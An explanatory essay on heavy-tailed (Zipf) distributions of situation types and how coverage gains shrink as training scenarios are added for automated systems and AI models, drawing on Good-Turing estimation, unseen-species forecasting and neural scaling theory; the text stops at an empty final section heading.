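# Heavy-tailed situations and diminishing coverage from added training scenarios

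## What does it mean for situations to have a heavy tail?

An automated system that drives a taxi or handles requests in an office encounters some situations every hour and others only once a year, and there may be thousands of different situations that rare. When the rare situations together make up a sizeable share of everything the system encounters, engineers say that the situations have a heavy tail, or a long tail. The name comes from the shape of a graph. If you rank the kinds of situation from most to least common and draw a bar for the frequency of each, the bars drop steeply on the left and then stay low for a long way to the right.

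Developers prepare such systems partly by constructing practice cases. A practice case for a common situation is useful every hour, but once the common situations are covered, the next case prepares the system for something it will seldom meet. How soon adding cases stops being worth the effort depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common situation to the rarer ones, and a simple law about ranks can quantify this.

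### Types, ranks and coverage

The unit for counting situations is the *situation type*, a class of cases that one response, or one skill, would handle. Cases that look much alike can belong to different types because they call for different behaviour. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving cars and describes two street scenes in which a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. In one, the pole stands in the ground and the person is a pedestrian, so the car stops, lets the person cross and drives on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, so the car has to stay put until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

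A *scenario* is one case of a situation type, constructed to train or test a system. An example is a particular simulated junction with a particular worker.

Now take an imagined company whose staff send an automated assistant about 45,000 requests a year, of 1,000 different types. Six of the types are these:

| Rank | Type of request | Requests a year | Share of all requests | Share held by this type and all more common ones |
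|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reset a password | 6,000 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 2 | Book a meeting room | 3,000 | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 3 | File an expense claim | 2,000 | 4.5% | 24.5% |
| 10 | Correct an address on an invoice | 600 | 1.3% | 39.1% |
| 100 | Reissue a payslip after a change of name | 60 | 0.13% | 69.3% |
| 1,000 | Get customs papers for a trade-fair stand | 6 | 0.013% | 100% |

In the simplest form of Zipf's law, the second most common type comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. The American linguist George Zipf made the law famous by counting words. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of the text and "of", the second most common word, for about 3.5%. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the physicist M. E. J. Newman lists many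 other quantities with a similar pattern, including book sales, telephone calls and family names, though the law often fits only part of the range.

The general law has one adjustable number:

frequency of the k-th most common type = C / k^s

Here C is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1, and s is the *Zipf exponent*. The table uses s = 1. With s = 2, the second type would come up a quarter as often as the first; with s = 0.5, it would come up about 71% as often. With a smaller s, the frequencies drop more slowly and the tail is heavier.

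The last column of the table gives the *coverage* a builder would have after making scenarios for the type in that row and every more common type. Coverage is the share of cases met in use that belong to a type the builder has made scenarios for or the system has already seen. Because it counts cases, a common type weighs more than a rare one. The top 100 types are a tenth of the catalogue but account for 69% of the requests. The remaining 31% is the uncovered share. Coverage is also the central quantity in a mathematical model of learning. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) defines a learner's experience as the set of situations it already knows how to handle, and its level of learning as the probability that the next situation belongs to that set.

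All of these numbers depend on *granularity*, which is how finely one divides situations into types. Suppose the builder discovers that expense claims need 20 different treatments, depending on the currency, whether receipts are missing and so on, and that each treatment applies to 100 claims a year. The company hasn't changed, but one common type has become 20 rare ones. A scenario for one of them covers 0.2% of requests, instead of the 4.5% the builder expected.

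People sometimes disagree about how hard a job is to automate because they differ on how finely to divide it into situations. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay on the limits of current training methods, describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. The essay objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so each would need its own training. The researcher was counting one situation type, while the essay counts one per laboratory. Finding out which count is right would take an experiment to test whether a single skill works in all of them.

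### The division at s = 1

Whether the rare types matter in total depends on whether the exponent s is above or below 1. The relevant sum is 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, taken over all types.

When s is greater than 1, the sum approaches a fixed number as the list of types grows. Types far down the list add next to nothing, and the common types hold most of the weight. When s is less than 1, the sum grows without limit, and each tenfold lengthening of the list adds more than the one before. The rare types then hold most of the weight, and the builder can't work out the common types' share without knowing how many types exist. When s is exactly 1, the sum still grows without limit, but slowly, with each tenfold lengthening adding about the same amount.

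Suppose a builder has covered the 100 most common types. With s = 1.5, these make up 95% of cases if there are 1,000 types in all and 92% if there are a million, so the total number of types hardly matters. It matters more when s is smaller. With the same increase in types, the share falls from 69% to 36% when s = 1, and from 30% to less than 1% when s = 0.5.

The cutoff at s = 1 is sharper in mathematics than in practice. With s = 1.1 and an endless list of types, the most common types do eventually account for most cases, but the top 100 cover only about 40%, and reaching 90% would take more than five billion types. An exponent slightly above 1 therefore helps little when the budget is limited.

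Authors also differ on whether they assume s is above or below 1. Novikov writes the exponent as 1 plus a positive number, so s is always above 1 in that model. Newman reports that most power laws found in nature have an exponent between 2 and 3, but that exponent describes how many items there are of each size. Converted to ranks, it gives an s between 0.5 and 1, where rare types dominate. Neither source establishes s for situations on a road or in an office, which would have to be counted.

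### Many rare types, or a few enormous events

"Heavy tail" has another common use that is easy to confuse with this one. In the office example, the tail consists of many rare types of situation, and the harm from each case is bounded. A request that the assistant cannot handle takes up an hour of somebody's time. Machine-learning researchers often mean this kind of tail. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) uses "long tail" for the rare and atypical examples in a dataset, and notes that modern datasets for recognising objects and labelling text follow distributions such as Zipf's.

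Elsewhere the phrase refers to single events of enormous size. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses "Extremistan" for domains in which rare events have a disproportionately large effect on the whole. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) gives the formal version, in which the sum of many observations is about as large as the largest one. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses "long-tailed" for domains where rare, extreme events can dominate the expected harm.

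The two senses share a name because power laws describe both the frequencies of words and the sizes of earthquakes and wars, but the shared name causes confusion. A passage in Nautilus defines long-tailed events as individually very rare but significant overall, then equates them with "black swans", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for rare shocks of great consequence. The two senses can even conflict. If we treat the frequency of each situation type as its size, and a few types make up most of the total, then the sizes have a heavy tail in the Extremistan sense. But this is the case where s is above 1, in which the rare types matter least.

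The value of partial progress depends on this difference. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a fire insurer that fixes problems as they arise. Within a few years it has stopped the $5 million fires that happened about once a year, and within a few decades the $25 million fires that happened about once a decade. It has eliminated 95% of fires, but its expected profit is still minus infinity because the expected loss came from the giant fires. By contrast, in an office where every failure wastes about an hour, an assistant that handles 95% of requests has removed 95% of the wasted time.

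Coverage suits the office kind of problem, but driving has features of both kinds. There are many rare types of road situation, and some can be fatal, which is why Koopman insists that risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems. A coverage figure for a self-driving car gives a potentially fatal situation no more weight than an awkward parking space, so reading it as a measure of safety is misleading.

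### Why buyers ask how many scenarios are enough

The question now has financial stakes because AI companies buy scenarios in bulk. A *training environment* is a simulated workplace, program or road, with tasks and an automatic check of success. Developers use it for reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe an environment that copies Excel. One task is to make a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

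Each such task is a scenario. A single spreadsheet environment might support hundreds of tasks, and the interviewees said each one usually costs $200 to $2,000. They also expected strong growth in enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, says that the leading AI laboratories have to work out how to cover "the full distribution" of working settings, applications and tasks in the economy. Foody adds that certain laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month, which would come to $100 million at the $2,000 per task that Foody quotes for legal work. Foody sells these tasks and has an interest in the need being vast, but a buyer spending that much has good reason to ask what the next 50,000 will add.

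The worry that added training scenarios will each contribute less coverage had appeared in writing on driving safety by 2018. Koopman's note *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warned that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat developers who drive until something fails, fix it and drive again. This was a hypothesis, and in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop presentation that October, Koopman (2018) put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Writers on AI have since raised a similar worry about office work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that no predefined set of skills could automate even one job, because the tasks differ from person to person and, for the same person, from day to day.

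The simplest form of the argument also assumes that each scenario covers only its own situation type. Novikov's model makes this assumption. It treats each situation as either mastered or not, and mastering one does not help with neighbouring ones. Novikov lists the absence of skill transfer and generalization among the model's limitations. The assumption may be too pessimistic. People can use programs they have never practised with, and if practice with expense claims in euros also teaches a system to handle claims in yen, one scenario is worth several rows of the table. The assumption may also be too optimistic, since Koopman points out that training a car on a situation it got wrong does not always fix the fault. Measurements are needed to show how far real systems depart from the assumption, and in which direction. Until they are available, the arithmetic that follows uses the assumption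 as it stands.

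## How fast does coverage grow as scenarios are added?

If each scenario covers only its own situation type, how fast coverage grows depends on the exponent s and the order in which the builder adds scenarios. In *ordered building*, the builder knows how often each type comes up and adds scenarios from the most common type to the rarest. No other order covers more with the same number of scenarios. A builder who doesn't know the frequencies can use *random collection*, which means recording cases as they turn up in use and making scenarios from them. Common types then recur often, while rare ones are slow to appear.

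### Building from the most common type downwards

Suppose that s is above 1 and that the list of types never ends. After the builder has covered the n most common types, the uncovered share is the sum of all the frequencies further down:

uncovered share = C/(n+1)^s + C/(n+2)^s + C/(n+3)^s + …

The constant C equals 1/ζ(s), where ζ(s) is the Riemann zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … from the previous section. When s = 2, the sum is 1.645, so the most common type accounts for 1/1.645, or 61%, of all cases. When s = 1.1, the sum is 10.58, and the most common type accounts for 9%.

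Because the terms shrink smoothly, their sum is close to the area under the curve C/x^s from n onwards. That area is C × n^-(s−1) / (s−1), which gives the growth law for ordered building:

uncovered share ≈ n^-(s−1) / ((s−1) ζ(s))

With s = 2 and six types covered, the formula gives 10.1%, while adding up the exact frequencies gives 9.3%. The gap narrows as n grows.

The n-th scenario adds C/n^s to coverage. With s = 1.5, the tenth scenario adds 1.2 percentage points, the hundredth adds 0.04 and the thousandth about 0.001. If every scenario takes the same effort to add, each point of coverage takes a thousand times as much effort around rank 1,000 as around rank 10.

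### Collecting cases as they turn up

A rough argument gives the law for random collection. After D cases, a type with frequency p has appeared about pD times, so the builder has almost certainly seen the types with frequency well above 1/D and missed those well below it. The boundary is the rank n where C/n^s = 1/D, or n = (CD)^(1/s). With s = 2, for example, 10,000 random cases put the boundary at about the 78th type. Substituting this n into the law for ordered building gives an uncovered share that falls as D^(−(s−1)/s).

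The rough argument ignores luck, since some types just above the boundary fail to appear and some below it appear early. Proposition 1 in Novikov's paper takes this into account with an integral:

1. The chance that one random case is not of type k is 1 − p_k, so the chance of never meeting type k in D independent cases is (1 − p_k)^D.
2. A type that the builder has never met adds its frequency p_k to the uncovered share. The expected uncovered share is therefore the sum of p_k (1 − p_k)^D over all types.
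3. When p_k is small, (1 − p_k)^D is close to e^(−p_k D). Putting in p_k = C/k^s and replacing the sum by an integral gives the integral of C y^(−s) e^(−C D y^(−s)) over all ranks y from 1 upwards.
4. Now let u = C D y^(−s), which is the number of times the builder can expect to have met the type at rank y. Rewritten in terms of u, the expression becomes (CD)^(1/s) / (sD), multiplied by the integral of u^(−1/s) e^(−u) from 0 to CD.
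5. As D grows, that last integral settles at a fixed number, Γ(1 − 1/s), a value of the gamma function. It is about 1.77 for s = 2 and 2.68 for s = 1.5.

The result is

uncovered share ≈ (C^(1/s) / s) × Γ(1 − 1/s) × D^-(s−1)/s

The integral gives the same exponent as the rough argument and adds the constant in front. Novikov writes s as 1 + β, so the exponent in the paper is β/(1 + β).

The result predates Novikov's paper, as the paper acknowledges. Hutter derived it in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) for a program that memorises the correct label of every item it has seen and fails on any new one. The program's error rate is therefore the chance that the next item is new, which is the uncovered share. Hutter's α is s − 1, and the exponent is again α/(1 + α). In simulations with s = 2 and s = 1.1, the error fell with exponents close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091.

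Mathematicians knew the law even earlier, from studying balls thrown at infinitely many boxes of unequal size. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys results that go back to Samuel Karlin. Its formula for the total frequency of the still-empty boxes matches the one above, with α in place of 1/s. The paper also proves that this total follows the curve in a single long run, so the law describes one builder as well as the average over many builders.

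### What the two laws imply

Both laws are power laws, so under each one, every halving of the uncovered share multiplies the required effort by a fixed factor. That factor is 2^(1/(s−1)) for ordered building and 2^(s/(s−1)) for random collection.

| s | Halving the uncovered share, ordered building | Halving the uncovered share, random collection | Types needed for 90% coverage, ordered building | Cases needed for 90% coverage, random collection |
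|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times as many types | 4 times as many cases | 6 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 8 times | 59 | 830 |
| 1.2 | 32 times | 64 times | 57,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1.1 | 1,024 times | 2,048 times | 5.7 billion | 340 billion |

Barber and Denain report a price range for scenarios that includes $1,000. At that price, and with one scenario per type, reaching 90% coverage by ordered building would cost $59,000 if s = 1.5, $57 million if s = 1.2 and $5.7 trillion if s = 1.1.

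The factor for random collection is always twice the factor for ordered building, because the uncovered share is also the chance that the next case belongs to a new type. Once the builder has halved that share, finding each new type takes twice as many cases.

Most of the added cases repeat types that are already covered. The number of different types among D random cases grows only as D^(1/s). Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law and use it to describe how vocabulary grows with the length of a text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives it from Zipf's law under broad conditions. With s = 1.5, the 830 cases in the table contain about 125 different types, and the other 700 or so cases are repeats.

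Repeats matter less if logging a case takes much less work than making a scenario. The builder can then discard the repeats and make 125 scenarios, compared with the 59 that a builder with perfect knowledge of the frequencies would need. Gnedin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of different types found grows, the uncovered share falls with the same exponent under random collection as under ordered building, and is larger only by a constant factor. With s = 1.5, random collection leaves about 46% more uncovered for the same number of types.

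### When all types are equally common

The heavy tail causes these slow returns. If a job instead has K equally common types, each new type in ordered building adds 1/K of coverage until none are left. Under random collection, the uncovered share after D cases is (1 − 1/K)^D, or about e^(−D/K). Each halving of that share takes a fixed number of further cases, about 0.69K, whereas under a Zipf law it requires multiplying the total number of cases by a fixed factor.

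With 1,000 equally common types, random collection reaches 90% coverage after about 2,300 cases and 99% after about 4,600. Under a Zipf law with s = 1.5, it reaches 90% after about 830 cases but 99% only after about 830,000, a thousand times as many.

Yet the heavy-tailed job looks easier at first. After 100 random cases, coverage is already about 80% with s = 1.5, because a few common types make up so many of the cases. With the 1,000 equal types, it is under 10%. The two curves cross at about 2,700 cases, at 93% coverage. After that, coverage grows much faster for the job with equal types. A system that handles four cases in five after a short effort may therefore be far from handling 99 in 100, and this is hard to tell from its early progress.

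### How a small error in s becomes a large error in cost

The last two rows of the halving table differ by only 0.1 in s, but the number of types needed for 90% coverage differs by a factor of 100,000. That number is a quantity close to 9 raised to the power 1/(s − 1). The exponent is 5 when s = 1.2 and 10 when s = 1.1. Doubling the exponent roughly squares the number of types, which raises it from tens of thousands to billions.

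Uncertainty about s matters less when the builder is estimating how much coverage a fixed number of scenarios will give. With scenarios for the 1,000 most common types, coverage is 99.9% for s = 2, 98% for s = 1.5, 78% for s = 1.2 and 53% for s = 1.1. A builder who is unsure whether s is 1.1 or 1.2 can still say that 1,000 scenarios will cover roughly half to four fifths of the cases, but can say almost nothing useful about how many scenarios it would take to reach 90%.

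All of these figures assume an endless list of types. A real list may be finite, and the difference is enormous near s = 1. The following table gives the number of types needed for 90% coverage by ordered building, first with an endless list and then with a list of one million types.

| s | Endless list | A million types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 59 | 58 |
| 1.2 | 57,000 | 7,300 |
| 1.1 | 5.7 billion | 62,000 |
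| 1 | impossible | 237,000 |
| 0.8 | impossible | 609,000 |

For s = 1.1, leaving only 10% of cases uncovered takes 5.7 billion scenarios if the list of types is endless, but only 62,000 if it stops at a million types. In the endless list, each type beyond the millionth is extremely rare, but together they make up 24% of all cases, so a builder would have to cover many of them to reach the 10% target.

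But a builder who assumes a cut-off needs a reason to think that the types actually stop, such as a fixed catalogue of forms or a closed set of machines. It isn't enough that any given type beyond the millionth will probably never come up during the system's lifetime. With s = 1.1 and an endless list, those types would together still account for one case in four. Dividing cases into finer types also moves the cut-off further away. Whether a sample of cases is enough to detect a cut-off, or to estimate s precisely, is a separate and difficult statistical question.

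### When s is 1 or less

When s is 1 or less, the list must be finite, as Hutter notes, because the frequencies on an infinite list could not add up to 1. Coverage is then the sum of 1/k^s over the types the builder has covered, divided by the same sum over all N types.

For s = 1, the sum over the first n types is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.577. With a million types, each tenfold increase in scenarios therefore adds about 16 percentage points of coverage, whether from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. For s below 1, each tenfold increase adds more than the last. Each additional scenario still adds less coverage than the one before it, because its type is rarer.

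| Types built, or cases collected | Ordered building, s = 1 | Random collection, s = 1 | Ordered building, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 53% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 69% | 61% |

Exponents in this range occur in board games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each board position came up while AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, trained on Connect Four and Pentago. The frequencies followed Zipf's law with s between about 0.8 and 1. Random play produced a similar law, which suggests that it arises because each move opens several continuations. Similar branching in work or driving might have the same effect, but the study covers only games. Board positions also divide situations very finely, since one skill can handle many positions.

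When cases are collected at random from a finite list of types, the uncovered share eventually stops following a power law and starts to fall exponentially. This happens once the builder has collected enough cases to meet even the rarest type several times. Hutter shows the beginning of this change with the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words appear only once. The error curve for learning to classify the words is close to a power law for a long stretch and then drops faster. With a million types and s = 1, the change comes late because the rarest type turns up only about once in 14 million cases.

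### The same law for skills inside a neural network

Researchers also use this mathematics to explain the scaling laws of language models. Under these laws, a model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction error, falls roughly as a power law as developers enlarge the model or its training set. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the knowledge needed to predict text consists of separate skills or facts, called *quanta*, each of which a model has either learned or not. It also proposes that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is needed to predict text follows a Zipf law.

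Let b be the average loss on a piece of text when the model lacks the quantum it needs, and a the loss when the model has it. After the model has learned the n most common quanta, its loss is

loss ≈ a + (b − a) × n^-(s−1) / ((s−1) ζ(s))

If every quantum takes up the same number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), then a model twice the size learns twice as many quanta, starting from the most common. As the model grows, the loss falls with exponent s − 1, as in ordered building, but with parameters counted instead of scenarios. As data is added, the loss falls with exponent (s − 1)/s, as in random collection.

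Michaud and colleagues also allow for a quantum that takes more than one example to learn. If the threshold is ten examples, the model needs about ten times as much data for the same coverage, but the exponent doesn't change. The same holds for a builder whose system needs several scenarios of each type. Under this theory, repeating old examples doesn't replace adding new ones. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the quanta to derive a joint law for model size and data, assumes that further passes over the same text create no new rare skills.

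To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a Zipf law with s = 1.4. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The network typically learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent. Averaging the loss over all 500 subtasks blended these abrupt drops into a smooth power law.

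The evidence from real language models is weaker. For the Pythia models, the loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, which implies s = 1.083. Michaud and colleagues then tried to observe the quanta directly. They took 10,000 words and word fragments that the smallest model predicted well, and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same internal mechanisms. The group sizes followed a slope of about 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. The two values of s are therefore compatible, which is mildly encouraging for the theory. The difference would still matter greatly to a builder, since halving the uncovered share takes about 4,200 times as many types with s = 1.083 and 18 times as many with s = 1.24.

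Other experiments raise doubts about the idea that a model learns each skill separately, at a speed set by the skill's frequency. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two independent tasks, one of them ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times its frequency would suggest. In their simplified model of training, the delay depended on the optimisation method, and the simplest method produced the full tenfold delay. In AlphaZero, Neumann and Gros found that the error was lowest on the most common positions, as expected if models learn in quanta. But the error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, without a sharp step between learned and unlearned positions, probably because positions are not independent. Both findings suggest that a model can learn rare types with less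 training than their frequency implies, provided they appear in the training data at all.

### Why a learning curve does not reveal its cause

Inferring the distribution of situations from a system's failure rate is risky, even if coverage is the only factor affecting that rate. A developer might plot the failure rate against the number of training cases and find a power law with exponent 1/3. That exponent implies a Zipf law with s = 1.5 if the cases arrived at random, but s = 1.33 if the developer added types from most to least frequent.

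Novikov's more basic objection is that at least three mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. The first is a heavy tail of situations. The second is variety among learners. If each learner improves exponentially but at a different pace, their average can follow a power law. The third is in the training procedure, where the error is made up of many components that shrink at different rates. Novikov concludes that one cannot tell from a learning curve which mechanism produced it. This is hard to reconcile with the bolder claim in the paper's introduction that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment, because two of the three mechanisms don't require a heavy tail of situations.

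An experiment supports the warning. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers, the type of model behind language models, to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The links were placed at random, so the points came up about equally often and the data contained no power law. If coverage alone governed learning, the error should have fallen exponentially as data was added. Instead, it fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.75, which fitted the results better than an exponential did.

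Part of the explanation may be that the next step of a random walk is uncertain. A learner has to estimate probabilities, and if it counts how often each step occurs, its error shrinks as 1/D, even when no step is rare. Hutter reaches the same conclusion for data with noisy labels, where the error no longer falls exponentially even if the number of types is finite. Many office tasks have this kind of noise, because two competent people would handle the same request differently.

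Theorists have proposed other origins for the power laws of language models. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates them to two statistical properties of language, without dividing knowledge into quanta. Dębowski instead derives them from Zipf's law, and calculates exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size from the statistics of text. An early study by Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. Published measurements vary so widely that Dębowski doubts whether derivations of this kind can fully account for them.

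A developer can still forecast the next round of training by extending a measured curve a little way, which assumes only that the trend continues. To work out s, or to decide whether the number of types is finite, the developer has to count the situations directly.

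## How can one tell how much is still uncovered?

To apply the growth laws, a builder has to know how often each type comes up, but has only a log of cases. Cohen, Routtenberg and Tong (2021) point out in *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation* that using raw frequencies as probabilities gives unseen types a probability of zero and tends to overstate the probabilities of types already seen. However, the number of types that appear exactly once in the log gives a clue about what is missing.

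### Counting the types seen once

The Good-Turing estimate, which came out of British codebreaking in the Second World War, is

uncovered share ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose a builder logs 10,000 cases and sorts them into 2,150 types, of which 1,720 appear only once. The estimated share of future cases that will belong to a type not in the log is 1,720/10,000, or about 17%. The builder still doesn't know what those types are or how many exist.

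Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. If we take one case out of the log and treat it as the next to arrive, it counts as new exactly when its type appears only once in the full log. Repeating this for all 10,000 cases gives 1,720 new ones. Strictly, this estimates the uncovered share after 9,999 cases, but one case makes almost no difference.

A type with frequency p appears exactly once in D cases with probability D × p(1 − p)^(D−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by D gives the expected share of cases whose type appears only once. The result, the sum of p(1 − p)^(D−1), is also the expected uncovered share after D − 1 random cases. This equality doesn't depend on the exponent s or the number of types, so it holds for any distribution. In the example, chance typically moves the estimate by about half a percentage point.

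Smaller logs give much rougher answers. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, compared five estimators of the uncovered share in 360 experiments on artificial populations and collections of text. For each configuration they ran 3,000 trials, each time drawing a random sample, computing the estimates and measuring the error on a separate block of cases. Their score is the mean error plus 1.96 standard deviations, averaged over groups of similar samples, so it describes a bad trial rather than a typical one. For Good-Turing on Zipf populations, the scores in percentage points were:

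| Zipf exponent | 25 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 27.2 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 25.2 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

A few hundred cases are therefore enough for a useful estimate, but 25 are not. A rival method that assumes a Pitman-Yor prior, a family of heavy-tailed distributions, did far worse, scoring between 6.8 and 16.8 points even with 1,000 cases.

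The study's main proposal is a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50% when much of the sample consists of types seen once. On the Zipf populations, the corrected scores never differed from Good-Turing's by more than 0.1 points. The correction also makes little difference in one of the paper's examples, in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers fell into six groups by meaning, three of which contained a single answer. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of meanings not yet given is 20%, the corrected estimate is 20.4%, and the true value is 21%. The original formula is good enough for a builder with a log of any size.

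### Estimating s from the same count

To predict how fast the 17% will fall, the builder needs s. If the tail follows a power law with s above 1, the count of single sightings provides this too:

1. Under random collection, the number of types in the log grows as D^(1/s).
2. The chance that the next case adds a type is the slope of that curve, which is (1/s) × (types seen) / D.
3. Good-Turing puts the same chance at (types seen once) / D.
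4. Setting the two equal gives 1/s ≈ types seen once / types seen.

In the example, 1,720/2,150 is 0.8, so s is about 1.25. Under random collection, halving the uncovered share takes 2^(s/(s−1)) times as many cases, which here is 2^5, or 32. The builder would therefore need 320,000 cases to get from 17% to under 9%. An office that handles 45,000 requests a year would take seven years to collect them, and by then the log would contain about 34,000 types.

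According to *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026), the British naturalist Alexander Corbet had already noticed that this ratio seemed to stay constant as he collected butterflies. Eriksson proves that, for tails close enough to a power law, the ratio's error shrinks at least as fast as D^(−1/(2s)). With s = 1.25, a hundred times as many cases would reduce the error by a factor of about six.

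*Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (Favaro and Naulet, 2021) estimates 1/s with a more elaborate formula, which also uses the numbers of types seen twice, three times and so on. In simulations with 10,000 cases drawn from an exact Zipf law with 1/s = 0.8, the typical error was about 0.006. An error twice that size would change the multiplier from 32 to about 26 or 40, depending on its direction. That range is tolerable for planning, but it assumes that the power law is exact.

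The ratio also can't be used to identify an s below 1, where the rare types hold most of the weight, because it can't exceed 1. A ratio close to 1 may mean that s is just above 1, that s is below 1, or that the log is too short for types to repeat.

### Forecasting how many new types will appear

A builder may also want to know how many new types the next batch of cases will bring, since each one may need its own scenario. Corbet faced this question in the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would yield. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the answer that I. J. Good and George Toulmin's later formula produces:

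118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Take a type that appears λ times on average in a log of the present size. The log misses it with probability e^(−λ), and a further batch t times as large contains it with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The chance that the type is new in the second batch is the product of the two, which expands to

e^(−λ) × (tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …)

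But e^(−λ)λ is the chance that the type appears exactly once in the log, e^(−λ)λ²/2 the chance that it appears exactly twice, and so on. Adding up over all types, and writing N1, N2 and N3 for the numbers of types seen once, twice and three times, gives the Good-Toulmin estimate:

new types ≈ t N1 − t² N2 + t³ N3 − …

For a very small batch, only the first term matters, and the formula reduces to Good-Turing. The full formula works well up to t = 1, when the new batch is as large as the log. Beyond that, the powers of t can make individual terms very large. At t = 2, a single species that Corbet had caught 15 times would change the forecast by 2^15, or 32,768 species.

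Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted addressed this problem in 1976 by asking how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different, and 14,376 of those appear only once. If new works of the same total length were discovered, they forecast, those works would contain about 11,430 words not found in the known ones. They also estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in the known works. This is a lower bound because any number of extremely rare words could remain without affecting the counts.

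To look further ahead than t = 1, Efron and Thisted multiplied the terms of the series by weights that shrink to zero, so that the high powers of t no longer dominate. Their method worked well in practice for decades before Orlitsky and colleagues proved how far it could be trusted. They showed that forecasts of this kind can hold for any distribution up to a t roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of cases, and that no method can do better without further assumptions. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a record of a million cases supports forecasts only about 1.5 times as far ahead, relative to its size, as a record of 10,000.

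Even within that range, a forecast's margin of error can be far too narrow. Eriksson drew samples of about 1,000 cases from a Zipf law with s = 1.25 and forecast the number of new types in a batch five times as large. Margins that allowed only for random variation were meant to contain the true number 95% of the time. They did so in 15% of trials for the smoothed estimator of Orlitsky and colleagues and in 96% for Eriksson's own new estimator.

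### What a power-law assumption adds

Favaro and Naulet get past the logarithmic limit by assuming that the frequencies of rare types approach a power law quickly enough. The number of types then grows as D^(1/s), so the forecast is simply

new types ≈ types seen × ((1 + t)^(1/s) − 1)

The paper's simulations include a Zipf law with s = 1.25, as in the worked example. The paper gives the sample size as 1,000, but the reported numbers of new types are impossible with so few cases and match a sample of 10,000. In the table below, the error is the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the expected number of new types.

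| Further cases | New types expected | Error, power-law method | Error, best method without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 1,741 | 3% | 4% |
| 20,000 | 3,025 | 3% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 12,483 | 3% | 76% |
| 400,000 | 39,783 | 3% | 97% |

Always predicting "none" would give an error of about 100%, so the methods without the assumption provide almost no information about the largest batch. The power-law method's error is only slightly higher for the largest batch than for the smallest.

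This comparison favours the power law, since the data came from one. Favaro and Naulet also found that assuming a power law helped with words from books and Wikipedia, email senders and Twitter hashtags, all of which have tails close to a power law. Eriksson tested a wider mix of data, including butterfly records, genome fragments and packs of trading cards, and found neither approach consistently better, even for distant forecasts. A power law is worth assuming when there is separate reason to believe the data follow one.

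### When the log is a poor guide

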